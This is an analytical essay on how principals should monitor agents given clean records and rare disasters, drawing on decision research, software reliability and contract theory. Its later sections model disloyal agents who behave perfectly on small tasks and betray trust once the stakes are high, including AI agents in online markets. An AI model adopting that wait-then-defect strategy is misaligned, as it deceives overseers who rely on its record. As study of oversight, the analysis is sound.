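Small samples could explain why people underweight rare events. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) attributes this explanation to Fox and Hadar, who proposed in 2006 that people see rare events less often than the true odds imply. Someone who draws seven times from the box with a 10% chance of losing 32 has a 48% chance of never seeing the loss. If he never sees it and takes the gamble, he is responding sensibly to a misleading sample.

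Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined 80 datasets to see how much this explains. The data covered 4,400 people who made about 45,000 choices after sampling the options, and about 2,200 people who made 31,000 choices after reading the odds. Choices in the two groups differed by 9.7 percentage points on one measure and 13.4 on another. The difference was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the table. When both options were risky, it nearly disappeared on the simpler measure and was considerably smaller on the other.

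People who could stop whenever they liked drew a median of only 14 times from the two boxes together when one option was certain. Across all the problems, they missed at least one possible outcome 36% of the time. Their choices mostly fitted what they had seen, so poor samples often led to bad choices. Those who had missed an outcome picked the option with the better average in their own sample 89% of the time, and those who had seen every outcome did so 66% of the time. By comparison, people who read the odds picked the option with the better true average only 55% of the time.

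But a careful learner wouldn't necessarily be misled in the same way. With a uniform prior, a learner who has seen no losses in seven draws still estimates a 1 in 9 (11%) chance of a loss on the next draw, slightly above the true 10%. To use this estimate, however, he has to know that a loss of 32 is possible, which he can't learn from a sample without losses. A principal usually has some idea of what could go wrong, so she has less excuse than the participants for treating an outcome she has never seen as impossible.

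Sampling error doesn't explain the whole difference. Wulff and colleagues list experiments that reduced or removed sampling error, such as by making people draw 100 times or by showing readers the exact frequencies that a sampler had met. The difference still averaged 14.8 points, but it varied widely. One experiment by Camilleri and Newell found a difference of 26.1 points with one method and 3.5 with another. Some of the methods also create problems. If a sampler never saw the loss, the reader who is shown his frequencies faces a trivial choice, and forcing someone to draw 100 times changes how he searches.

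Wulff and colleagues therefore looked for choices where the frequencies people saw were within a tenth of the true probabilities. The difference persisted among the 3,681 they found, and it appeared in five of the six problems with enough data to examine separately. They call small samples the largest cause of the difference but not the only one. Barron and Ursino also argue that the underweighting goes beyond sampling error.

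In *The reversed description-experience gap*, Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues report two reanalyses and three new experiments in which the usual pattern reversed once they had controlled for biases in sampling. Part of the conflict may come from the choice of problems. This study and one other supplied more than half of the choices between two risky options in Wulff and colleagues' data, and such choices show little or no gap. A principal who weighs the certain cost of a check against an uncertain loss is choosing between a safe option and a risky one, where the gap is largest.

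These figures compare samplers with readers, who tend to give rare events too much weight, so they don't measure departures from the correct answer. In the top row of the table, the options cost 3 and 3.2 on average, so neither choice is clearly a mistake. Any gap that remains after removing sampling error could come from samplers worrying too little about rare events or from readers worrying too much.

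### Rare targets in visual search

Unlike people in the gambling experiments, who see every outcome they draw, a monitor may have to find a failure before she can count it, and failures are harder to find when they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for pictures of tools among other objects. Searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They also decided more quickly that an image held no tool when tools were rare. In 2007 Wolfe and other colleagues repeated the test with realistic X-ray images of baggage, and searchers missed 46% of the rare targets.

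*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) gives the usual explanation for why searchers often miss rare targets. When targets are rare, searchers make fewer false alarms as well as fewer correct detections, which suggests that they demand stronger evidence before reporting a target. They also give up sooner on images that seem empty. Haste accounts for part of the effect in simple displays, where searchers who can change their last answer often correct their misses.

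Demanding stronger evidence for a rare target is rational up to a point. According to signal detection theory, the standard account of such decisions, a searcher should report a target only if what she sees is at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from an image with a target as from one without, where p is the share of images that contain a target. If both errors cost the same, this cut-off is 1 when p is 50% and 99 when p is 1%.

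Suppose each image gives the searcher a randomly varying impression, and a target raises the average by three standard deviations. An ideal searcher would then miss the following share of targets.

| Images with a target | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The same | 7% |
| 1% | The same | 51% |
| 1% | 5 times as much | 31% |
| 1% | 20 times as much | 17% |
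| 1% | 100 times as much | 7% |

These assumptions reproduce the 7% miss rate that Wolfe and colleagues found with common targets. The 30% miss rate they found with rare targets is close to ideal if a miss is about five times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio is reasonable in a laboratory game, but a miss at an airport or in a cancer clinic is surely much worse, and the same miss rate there would be a serious error. So these experiments show that searchers respond to rarity, but they can't show whether searchers respond too much unless the experimenter sets the penalty for each error.

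Searchers also seem to adjust to the frequency of each kind of target separately. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The underlying research article, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, draws on millions of searches and finds that detection varies with the logarithm of an item's frequency. The article also reports that cancer appears in about 0.5% of mammograms, while one specific marker of possible cancer appears in fewer than 0.05%.

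A monitor's success with common failures is weak evidence of how well she would spot an unusual one. Her record also understates how often failures occur. If an item appears in 0.15% of bags and players in a bag-searching game find it 27% of the time, they will report it in only 0.04% of bags. If a principal estimates an agent's failure rate from the failures she has noticed, and then looks less carefully because the rate seems low, she will notice even fewer and lower her estimate again. Each step may be a reasonable response to what she has seen, but together they lead to too little monitoring. Planting known targets and telling searchers whether they found them reduces the problem, but mainly for the kinds of target planted.

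Poor detection can also make it rational to monitor less. In the one-period rule, a check is worthwhile only if the probability of failure exceeds c/(d × L). With a cost of $10 and a loss of $1,000, this threshold rises from about 1.1% to 3.7% if the chance that a check prevents a failure falls from 90% to 27%. A principal who stops checking because her checks rarely find anything may be right that the checks she can make aren't worth their cost, but she would do better to improve them if she can.

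### Telling bias from updating

A complacent monitor and one who updates rationally both check less as a clean record grows. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to compare actual checking with the Bayesian optimum for the same stakes and record. The optimum also depends on the monitor's starting belief, so the experimenter has to control that too. Camerer and Weigelt controlled it in their lending experiments by telling lenders what share of borrowers had honest payoffs.

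An experimenter could test monitoring by giving participants the agent from the one-period example, who is either careful and never fails or careless and fails on 5% of tasks. With the costs from that example, including $1,000 for a failure, a participant should stop checking after 25 clean tasks. If a failure costs $10,000 instead, they should stop after 74. Someone who stops after 10 in both cases has relaxed too early, because a check at that point still prevents an expected loss of about $17 when a failure costs $1,000 and $170 when it costs $10,000. If participants discover some failures only by checking, each check also gives them information, so they should stop even later.

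How participants respond to the stakes is as informative as how often they check. A monitor who weighs the effort of checking against the possible loss should keep checking for much longer when that loss is ten times as large, whereas one who is bored or distracted has no reason to. The experimenter should also record each look, for example with an eye tracker, because the number of failures participants detect depends on both how often they look and how well they see.

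The studies here meet parts of this standard. The flight-simulation model comes closest because it compares a calculated optimum with how people divided their attention. But that optimum is the same at every level of reliability, so the comparison doesn't test whether people overreact to a clean record. Wulff and colleagues note that, in the gambling experiments, the best number of draws depends on the cost of drawing, the value of a correct choice and the person's prior beliefs. Drawing was free apart from the time and effort, and participants began with no information about the gambles, so a median of 14 draws may or may not be too few.

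A thesis, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, compares how well people used an automated aid's advice with a statistical optimum. The aid was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. People did better with the two more reliable aids than with the worst one, but still fell far short of the optimum, whether the aid expressed its confidence as ratings, likelihood ratios or words. They came nearest to the optimum with the least reliable aid, probably because ignoring poor advice loses little accuracy. The thesis doesn't measure how often people check the advice, and falling short of the optimum doesn't prove that they trusted the aid too much. Someone who always agreed with the 96% aid would be right 96% of the time, so anyone who scores lower with its help must be overruling it too often.

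## What a clean record says about rare disasters

A monitor who overlooks rare failures will overrate an agent. But even a principal who notices every failure and updates her beliefs correctly learns little from a clean record about the risk of a disaster that hasn't happened yet. This is true even if the agent means well and would fail only by accident. The risk is harder to judge when an agent may be behaving well on small jobs while waiting for a large one.

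### Changing only the size of the loss

In the one-period example, where a failure costs $1,000, a principal who starts with a uniform prior stops checking after 88 clean tasks. If a failure instead costs $100 million and nothing else changes, a $10 check that prevents 90% of failures is worth its cost while the chance of failure on the next task is above 10/(0.9 × 100,000,000), or one in nine million. Her estimate of that chance after n clean tasks is 1/(n + 2), so it falls to one in nine million only after about nine million clean tasks, which would take 246 years at 100 tasks a day.

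Those checks would cost $90 million altogether, still less than one disaster. After 88 clean tasks her estimate is 1 in 90, as before, but a check then saves $1 million on average instead of $10.

The answer is very different under a different starting belief. If she assumes, as in the careful-or-careless example, that the agent either never fails or fails on 5% of tasks, she would stop checking after 25 clean tasks when a failure costs $1,000 and after 254 when it costs $100 million. She checks only about ten times as long for a loss 100,000 times larger. She stops this early because she has ruled out, without any evidence, an agent who fails once in 100,000 tasks. The table shows what happens if she gives that possibility a 1% chance.

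| Starting belief | Clean tasks before she stops, if a failure costs $1,000 | If a failure costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Careful or careless, equally likely | 25 | 254 |
| The same, plus a 1% chance that he fails once in 100,000 tasks | 25 | 59,000 |
| Every failure rate equally likely | 88 | 9,000,000 |

The 1% suspicion has no effect on how much to monitor when the stakes are low, but it is the main consideration when they are high. A few hundred clean tasks barely reduce it, because an agent who fails once in 100,000 tasks would almost always have the same record.

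### The rule of three

By the *rule of three*, if nothing has failed in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The bound comes from setting the probability of n clean trials, (1 − q)ⁿ, equal to 5% and solving for the failure rate q. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

After 88 clean tasks, the 95% upper bound on the agent's failure rate is about 3.4%. An agent who fails more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of producing the record. An agent who fails on 3% of tasks would have had about a 7% chance, so the principal can't confidently rule him out. She would need 27 million clean tasks to lower the bound to one in nine million.

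The rule of three doesn't require a prior, but it gives her only a bound, and she needs an estimate to decide whether to check. With a uniform prior, the estimate after f failures in n tasks is (f + 1)/(n + 2). A common alternative, Jeffreys's prior, puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1 and gives (f + 0.5)/(n + 1). If the agent has failed ten times, the two estimates differ by about 5%, which hardly matters. If he has never failed, the first is twice the second, and the principal who uses Jeffreys's prior stops checking after 4.5 million tasks instead of nine million. Both priors are attempts to represent ignorance, but when the data contain no failures, the numerator of the estimate comes entirely from the prior.

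### Why testing cannot establish ultra-high reliability

Engineers met this problem when they began to use software to control aircraft and nuclear plants. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure.

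They ask what an engineer can conclude from a test of t₀ hours without a failure. If she begins with no idea of the failure rate, the probability that the system survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the chance of no failure is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion further hours, it would need to have already run for a billion hours without failing, or about 114,000 years. Likewise, the agent with 88 clean tasks has about a 50% chance of completing the next 88 cleanly.

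She could start with a more favourable belief, but then her conclusion comes mostly from that belief. Littlewood and Strigini suppose that she wants an even chance of a million hours without failure and can test for only 1,000. In one of their examples, she must think before the test that the chance is 45.8%, and in another, 49.9%. The 1,000 clean hours raise her estimate by about four percentage points in the first case and a tenth of a point in the second.

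Finding and fixing faults improves a system less and less as testing goes on. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from tests of a command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the rest take longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and nobody can predict how bad it will be.

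Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take, on average, to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. It would take over 1.1 million years with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once, and one failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

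Butler and Finelli also reject a popular way around the problem, in which several teams write separate versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program each processed a million inputs, and they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because some inputs are harder than others.

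A long clean record can hide this dependence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be about 3 in ten billion per hour. If joint failures actually come once in ten million hours, engineers could test the system for 100 years and most likely never see one. They would then believe the system is about 300 times safer than it is. A principal makes the same mistake if she adds a second inspector, when each inspector misses 1% of failures, and concludes that one in 10,000 will get past both. The second inspector may well miss the same failures as the first.

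### Prior knowledge and self-driving cars

Human drivers in the United States cause roughly one death per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving car company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take nearly 14 years to drive that far, and any major change to the software during that time would cast doubt on whether the earlier miles were still good evidence.

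Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) accept that demonstrating safety by road testing alone requires infeasible mileage. They object that the earlier calculations ignore everything engineers know before the car reaches the road, which could help a great deal if the design gives strong reasons to expect safety. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, uses this knowledge without overstating it. An assessor states only a belief she can defend, such as being 99% sure that the failure rate is below some level. Many priors are consistent with that belief, and she uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

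The principal who fears a $100 million loss can apply this. Suppose she has good grounds to be 99% sure that the agent fails less than once in 100 million tasks, and no view about the other 1%. The most pessimistic prior puts that 1% on a failure rate of about 1/n, where n is the number of clean tasks so far, because a much higher rate would probably have caused a failure already and a much lower one would add little to the danger. She can then calculate how many clean tasks it takes for her estimated failure rate to fall to one in nine million, when checks stop being worthwhile.

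| Starting confidence that he fails less than once in 100 million tasks | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,800,000 |
| 90% | 390,000 |
| 99% | 37,000 |
| 99.9% | 3,600 |

For cars, an assessor who is 90% sure that the death rate is below one per billion miles would need about 4.4 million clean miles to lower her estimate to one per 100 million. A test fleet can drive that far in a few months.

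Prior knowledge can replace most of the testing, but someone has to provide it. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether a developer's past successes could provide it. An engineer who started with no opinion of a method would need to see it produce 98 successful systems out of 98 to be 99% sure that the next one would succeed. The engineer would also need to know that each of those systems met the standard that testing can't confirm.

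Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing safety-critical systems from operational testing*, explain that most established ways of gaining assurance about a design don't work for systems built with machine learning, so assessors have to rely more on the operating record. A principal overseeing such a system therefore has a greater need for a strong prior but less evidence to justify one.

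### How economic models leave disasters out

Economists who model monitoring seldom have to deal with rare disasters, because their assumptions keep losses small, most obviously by capping them. Diamond's lender can lose only the unit she lent, and a lender in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment could lose 100 francs. With stakes like these, a principal can learn what she needs to know from a few dozen rounds and can tolerate an occasional bad surprise.

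Another assumption is limited liability, meaning that an agent can't lose more than he has. This one is realistic. In *Large Risks, Limited Liability and Dynamic Moral Hazard*, Biais, Mariotti and colleagues (2010) note that the damage from an industrial accident often exceeds the managers' wealth and even the company's net worth. They cite *Ohio v. Kovacs*, a US Supreme Court case in which a polluter used bankruptcy to escape an order to clean up a toxic waste site.

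Limited liability weakens the idea that a valuable reputation keeps an agent honest. Suppose care costs him $10,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a failure from 20% to 10%. If he would lose his job after a failure, he takes care as long as the job is worth at least $100,000 to him, which is $10,000 divided by 0.1. If care instead lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000, the job must be worth at least $10 million. The size of the disaster doesn't affect this calculation because he won't pay for the damage. An agent with an excellent reputation may therefore have little reason to guard against a disaster so rare that it will probably never happen in his career.

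The principal in these models bears the whole loss from a disaster, but real principals often bear only part of it. If a disaster would do $100 million of damage, a company that would go bankrupt after losing $1 million has no financial reason to count the other $99 million, which falls on its neighbours, its customers or the taxpayer. It would stop checking after about 90,000 clean tasks, a hundredth of the number that would make sense if it bore the whole loss. Biais and colleagues report a similar concern in the economics of accident law, where Steven Shavell argued that compulsory full insurance leads a firm to take no care at all if insurers can't observe how careful it is.

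A failure in the models also ends only one relationship. When a borrower defaults, the lender goes on lending to others. A principal who is ruined by an agent's mistake loses all her other business too, so L should include the value of that business. If it is worth another $100 million, she should keep checking for 18 million clean tasks instead of nine million.

Finally, most of the models treat periods as independent, but many disasters happen only under particular conditions. Suppose a market crash comes about one year in twenty, and a broker makes 10,000 trades without trouble in five calm years. There is a 77% chance of getting through five years without a crash, so his record is unremarkable. The rule of three would put an upper bound of 3 in 10,000 on his chance of trouble per trade, but the principal has no observations of how he trades in a crash.

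### Larger projects as a reward

Biais and colleagues built a model in which large accidents do happen. An agent runs a project of size X, such as a factory or a trading business. It earns a steady profit but occasionally loses C per unit of size. These losses arrive at random, at rate λ if the agent takes care and at the higher rate λ + Δλ if he doesn't. Neglecting safety gives him a private benefit B per unit of size. The principal, who could be an investor, an insurer or society at large, covers all the losses and can't see how careful the agent is.

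She keeps him careful by promising future pay and cutting the promise after every loss. Each cut has to be at least

X × B/Δλ

After a loss, the principal has to cut the agent's promised pay by at least B/Δλ per unit of project size, or he gains more by neglecting safety than he risks. Limited liability means the promise can't go below zero, so when it is already low, she can't cut it enough to deter him. She shrinks the project instead, which reduces both his temptation and the damage he can do. Suppose B/Δλ is 1 and she has promised him 1.6 per unit of size. A loss reduces the promise to 0.6, and she then has to cut the project to 60% of its size so that the promise is again 1 for each remaining unit.

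A long run without losses has the opposite effect. The agent's promised pay grows, and once he has enough at stake, the principal enlarges the project. If the run continues, she also starts to pay him. She invests first because investment benefits them both and because a bigger project makes it cheaper to delay his pay.

A clean record lets an agent run a larger project, and since losses are proportional to size, he can then cause larger accidents. This makes sense in the model because everyone knows λ and Δλ from the start, so no one learns anything about the project's danger from a clean run. It matters only as the condition for the agent's reward. The principal can also pay for any loss, however large, so she faces no risk of ruin.

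The policy looks less safe if she doesn't know the loss rate and has to infer it. After t years without a loss, the rule of three puts her upper bound at 3/t losses a year. If the project grows by 5% a year, the cost of a loss grows in proportion to e^(0.05t), so the upper bound on her expected yearly loss is

3C × e^(0.05t)/t

for a project that started at size 1. This falls at first as the record lengthens. It reaches its lowest point after 20 years, at 0.41C, and then rises, reaching 0.55C after 40 years. From then on the project grows faster than the evidence for its safety, even if nothing ever goes wrong. This is an upper bound, not a forecast, but she has no way to tell from the record how far below it the truth lies.

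### Monitoring that stops after a clean run

*Optimal Monitoring Schedule in Dynamic Contracts* (Chen, Sun and Xiao, 2020) adds monitoring to that model and keeps the size of the job fixed. Its example is a Thai bank that hires an outside company to support its computer systems and occasionally sends its own staff to work alongside the contractors. Each accident costs the principal K. Monitoring costs m a year and guarantees that the agent takes care while it lasts.

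She again keeps track of the future pay she has promised him, W. The smallest cut that deters him from neglecting his work is β = b/Δλ, where b is what he saves by neglect. When W is below β she can't cut it by enough, so she has to monitor him. In the basic version, where both sides discount the future at the same rate ρ, W follows these rules:

- While she monitors him, W grows at rate ρW, and accidents don't reduce it.
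- While she doesn't, W grows faster, at ρW + βλ, but each accident cuts it by β.
- Once W reaches an upper limit, she pays him enough each year to hold it there.

Suppose care costs the agent $10,000 a year and reduces accidents from 0.5 to 0.3 a year, so that β is $50,000. Suppose also that the discount rate is 10% and the upper limit on W is $180,000. After a long run without accidents, the principal doesn't monitor the agent and pays him $33,000 a year on top of his costs. One accident reduces W to $130,000 and stops his pay for about 20 months. Three accidents in quick succession reduce W to $30,000, and the principal then monitors him for about five years. Accidents spread over a long period need not bring monitoring back, since W recovers in between.

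The principal stops monitoring after a long clean run, at least until accidents cluster. If monitoring is cheap enough, though, she monitors the agent all the time and promises him nothing.

K, the loss from an accident, has no effect on this schedule. It matters only for whether the agent's care is worth having at all. Monitoring and promised pay both secure full effort, and therefore the same accident rate, so the principal only has to find the cheapest mixture of the two. Chen and colleagues explain in the 2018 version of the paper that if the loss varies at random, independently of the agent's effort, K can stand for its average. An accident that always costs $1 million therefore leads to the same monitoring as one with a 1-in-1,000 chance of costing $1 billion.

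That would be wrong if monitoring also caught a careful agent's mistakes, as inspections do in the one-period rule. Suppose the bank's staff prevented half of the 0.3 accidents that still happen each year. They would save 0.15 × K a year besides keeping the contractor careful. If K is $100 million, that is $15 million a year, and the bank should probably never withdraw them.

Even without that change, the model gives little reason to stop monitoring for rare disasters, because β is larger when care reduces the accident rate by less. In the earlier example, where care costs $10,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by 1 in 1,000, β is $10 million. The principal must owe the agent at least that much in future pay before she can leave him unmonitored, and paying him just enough to keep the debt at that level would cost about $1 million a year. Chen and colleagues point out that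 nobody would believe a promise beyond the principal's means. If she can't credibly promise $10 million, she has to monitor him for as long as he has the job, however long his clean record is.

### What a principal can learn without a disaster

A principal usually knows more about how disasters happen than a uniform prior assumes. Suppose she lists 1,000 different disasters an agent might cause and starts with a uniform prior on the probability of each. After 88 clean tasks, she would put each at 1 in 90 and expect about 11 disasters on the next task. Nobody would believe that forecast, so the figure of nine million tasks can't sensibly apply to every danger she can name. She knows that most of the disasters she can imagine would need several things to go wrong at once.

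Near misses are one source of such knowledge. Suppose the agent has made 100 serious errors in 100,000 tasks and a second safeguard has caught all of them. By the rule of three, the safeguard misses at most 3% of errors, so the chance of a disaster is at most 0.1% × 3%, or 3 in 100,000. She would get the same bound just by counting 100,000 tasks without a disaster. But because she knows about the near misses, she can test the safeguard directly by planting errors. If it catches 27,000 out of 27,000, the bound on the chance of a disaster falls to about one in nine million. That takes about 127,000 trials in total, compared with 27 million if she only counted tasks without a disaster. She can also watch for a rise in near misses. If serious errors triple, so does the risk, and she can act before a disaster happens.

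This assumes that the planted errors are as hard to catch as the real ones, and that the safeguard is no more likely to fail when the agent fails. Both assumptions are open to the objection Butler and Finelli raised about separately written programs.

Stress tests work well for physical objects such as bridges. Strain rises smoothly with load, so testing a bridge with several times the heaviest traffic it will carry tells engineers a lot about how it will perform on ordinary days. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that this carries over to software, which fails on particular combinations of events instead of gradually giving way. They regard stress tests of software as mainly a way to find bugs. Fast simulation can help when a system receives inputs rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system handles one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could confirm a one-in-a-billion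 failure rate for a ten-hour mission in about 16 days. For a system that handles ten inputs a second, it would take over a million years.

Knowing how a system works can support stronger conclusions than its record alone. *Littlewood and Rushby’s Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how a system's design can determine the way its chance of failure is calculated, so that an assessor needs only simple arithmetic. For example, a complicated main system might fail once in 10,000 demands and have a backup simple enough that it may contain no faults. If there is a 1% chance that the backup is faulty, and the assessor assumes that a faulty backup always fails together with the main system, the chance of both failing is at most one in a million. She can multiply the two numbers only if her doubts about them are unrelated. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying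 Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case.

Checking every task for every possible disaster would also bankrupt a principal long before it prevented one. At $10 a check, looking for 1,000 disasters would cost $10,000 on a task that might be worth $50. But few tasks can cause a $100 million loss. If one in 1,000 can, and she can tell which, checking only those at $10 each costs an average of one cent per task. She can afford to do that indefinitely and use the agent's record to decide how closely to check the rest.

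She can also reduce L directly. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be ultra-reliable, for example by adding simple, separate safety systems. Under British nuclear guidelines at the time, assessors could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its record. A company can do something similar by requiring a second signature on any payment above $1,000. Because this rule enforces the loss cap on payments below that limit, 88 clean payments may be enough there.

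## Whether good conduct at low stakes predicts conduct at high stakes

A careless agent makes mistakes on small jobs as well as large ones, so a long clean record is good evidence that he isn't careless. But an agent who fails on purpose can choose when to fail, and he may do every small task perfectly until he reaches one where betraying the principal is worth it.

Suppose a principal thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent is careless and fails one task in 100, and a 99% chance that he never fails. A careless agent would complete 500 tasks without a failure about 0.7% of the time, so after 500 clean tasks the chance that he is careless drops to about 0.007%. If a failure on the next task would cost $100 million, the expected loss from carelessness is only about $66.

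Now suppose the 1% is instead the chance that the agent is disloyal, meaning that he behaves well on every task worth less than $1 million and steals the first larger sum he handles. Loyal and disloyal agents have identical records on small tasks, so the chance that he is disloyal stays at 1% after 500 tasks or 500,000. The expected loss on the first $100 million task is then $1 million. Even if she puts the chance of disloyalty at one in 10,000, the expected loss is $10,000, about 150 times the loss from carelessness.

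### An adviser who waits for a larger gain

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) explains why a disloyal agent might behave well for a time and then betray the person relying on him. When someone doesn't know an adviser's motives, he can show that he is reliable only through his conduct, so he builds a reputation by giving her accurate and valuable information. A disloyal adviser has the same reason to be accurate, because people act only on advice they trust, but at some point he gains more by using that trust to deceive her than by keeping it.

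In a simple example, each piece of advice concerns a sum of money that is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million. If the adviser misleads the principal, he pockets the sum, she finds out, and she never trusts him again. Honest advice neither costs nor earns him anything. He should cheat once the sum is at least as large as what he can expect by waiting. Measured in millions of dollars, that cut-off x satisfies

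x = β × (1 + x²)/2

where β is what a dollar from the next piece of advice is worth to him now, and (1 + x²)/2 is the average of whichever is larger, the next sum or x.

| Value of β | Smallest sum he cheats on | Honest pieces of advice first, on average | Total sum those concern | Average sum he takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $627,000 | 1.7 | $0.5 million | $813,000 |
| 0.99 | $868,000 | 6.6 | $2.8 million | $934,000 |
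| 0.999 | $956,000 | 21.9 | $10.4 million | $978,000 |

In Diamond's lending model, a patient borrower stays honest because he values future loans. For an adviser who earns nothing from honest work, patience is only a reason to wait for a larger sum before cheating.

If good advice earns the principal 10% of the sum involved, the most patient adviser in the table makes her about $1.04 million and then costs her $978,000, so she ends up slightly better off than with no adviser. If good advice earns her only 5%, she ends up worse off. The two less patient advisers each cost her more than they make her at both rates.

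The person being advised learns almost nothing about whether her adviser is loyal. A disloyal adviser who cheats only above a cut-off gives the same advice as a loyal one on any smaller sum. A single honest answer above the cut-off would prove that he isn't this kind of adviser, but she doesn't know where the cut-off is, and with the most patient adviser only about 4% of sums exceed it.

Honesty about large sums is weaker evidence of loyalty if the principal starts out suspicious. If a disloyal adviser always lied about large sums, a suspicious principal would ignore his advice on them, and he would gain nothing by lying. Morris (1997), who extended Sobel's model, describes the disloyal adviser as sometimes telling the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lying to exploit it.

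### Loyal advisers with a reputation to protect

Sobel assumed that a loyal adviser always tells the truth. Morris dropped this assumption and found that a loyal adviser may lie too, especially when little is at stake.

Suppose some investment advisers are biased because they want to sell shares they hold. Loyal advisers recommend buying half the time and biased ones 90% of the time. A client who is 80% sure that her adviser is loyal becomes 69% sure if he recommends buying and 95% sure if he doesn't. A loyal adviser who has found a good investment may therefore keep quiet about it so that she will listen to him later. In Morris's model, making the recommendation that biased advisers favour lowers an adviser's reputation even if it turns out to be right.

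An adviser's conduct depends on how important the decision is. If it is important enough, there is an equilibrium in which a loyal adviser tells the truth, because bad advice would do the client too much harm. If it is unimportant enough, his advice conveys no information in any equilibrium. A client risks least by trying out a new adviser on unimportant decisions, but there she may hear only what he thinks a loyal adviser would say. Conduct at low stakes can therefore make an adviser seem more honest than he would be at high stakes, or less, since a loyal adviser may be more honest when the stakes are high.

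### An agent who shapes the evidence

A disloyal agent may also have to pay to look good. Ekmekci, Gorno and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Manipulable Signals*, model a venture capital firm that funds a start-up and receives regular performance reports, such as subscription growth. The start-up knows whether its project is worth funding, but the investor doesn't. A good project's reported performance X grows at an average rate μ, with random noise of size σ. A bad project's follows

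dX = μα dt + σ dB

where dB is the noise and α, between 0 and 1, is how fully the start-up imitates a good project, for example by buying customers with special promotions. Imitation costs it money. The investor wants to keep funding good projects and drop bad ones, and gets a chance to stop at random moments.

She learns from the difference between the two growth rates, μ(1 − α). The logarithm of the odds that the project is bad rises on average at a rate of

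(μ(1 − α)/σ)²/2

Suppose μ/σ is 2 when time is measured in years. If a bad start-up doesn't imitate a good one, the odds that it is bad rise twentyfold in about a year and a half. If it closes 90% of the gap, the same rise takes about 150 years.

A patient bad start-up imitates a good one most when the investor is about to stop funding it. It makes no effort when its reputation is very bad, or when its reputation is so good that she is unlikely to drop it soon. Suppose it doesn't imitate at all when she thinks there is a 30% chance that the project is bad. Expected performance is then 70% of a good project's. If it closes 90% of the gap when the chance is 50%, expected performance rises to 95%, although her opinion of the project has fallen. Ekmekci and colleagues suggest that this may explain why Theranos, WeWork and Luckin Coffee reported impressive results not long before investors withdrew,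 though these examples only fit the model and don't test it.

More precise reports can leave the investor worse off. If she has frequent enough chances to stop, a bad start-up responds to greater precision by imitating a good one more, because she would otherwise identify it quickly. As the noise disappears, the reports become worthless to her, while moderately noisy ones help. Delays in her decisions can also help, since they reduce the start-up's reason to fake its results. If both sides are extremely patient, she learns nothing useful, because she can't promise not to use what she learns against the start-up.

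In this model, the principal can most easily tell a good agent from a bad one when she trusts him most, because a bad agent with a secure reputation doesn't bother to fake good results. If she keeps checking a trusted agent's results, she may learn more from each one than she did when she had doubts. Sobel's disloyal adviser keeps pretending even when he is trusted, because he is waiting for a larger gain, whereas the start-up only wants its funding to continue.

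### When a good reputation attracts more to steal

An agent with a good reputation usually gets more work, so he has both more to lose and more to gain by cheating. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) weighs these effects for agents who can abandon their identity and start again under a new one. Its main application is online markets where AI agents sell services and are paid through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. An agent there can have a permanent entry in a public register, with ratings attached, but the entry need not identify the person or company behind it.

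The volume of business v that an agent attracts depends on its average rating and on how long a record supports that rating. It earns a fee f on each unit of business, or it can steal a share θ of the current volume, pay a cost to re-enter the market, and restart with almost no reputation. Let β be the value now of a unit received next period. When reputations change slowly, temptation grows with reputation if

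θ > f/(1 − β)

The right side is the value of collecting the fee on one unit of business for ever.

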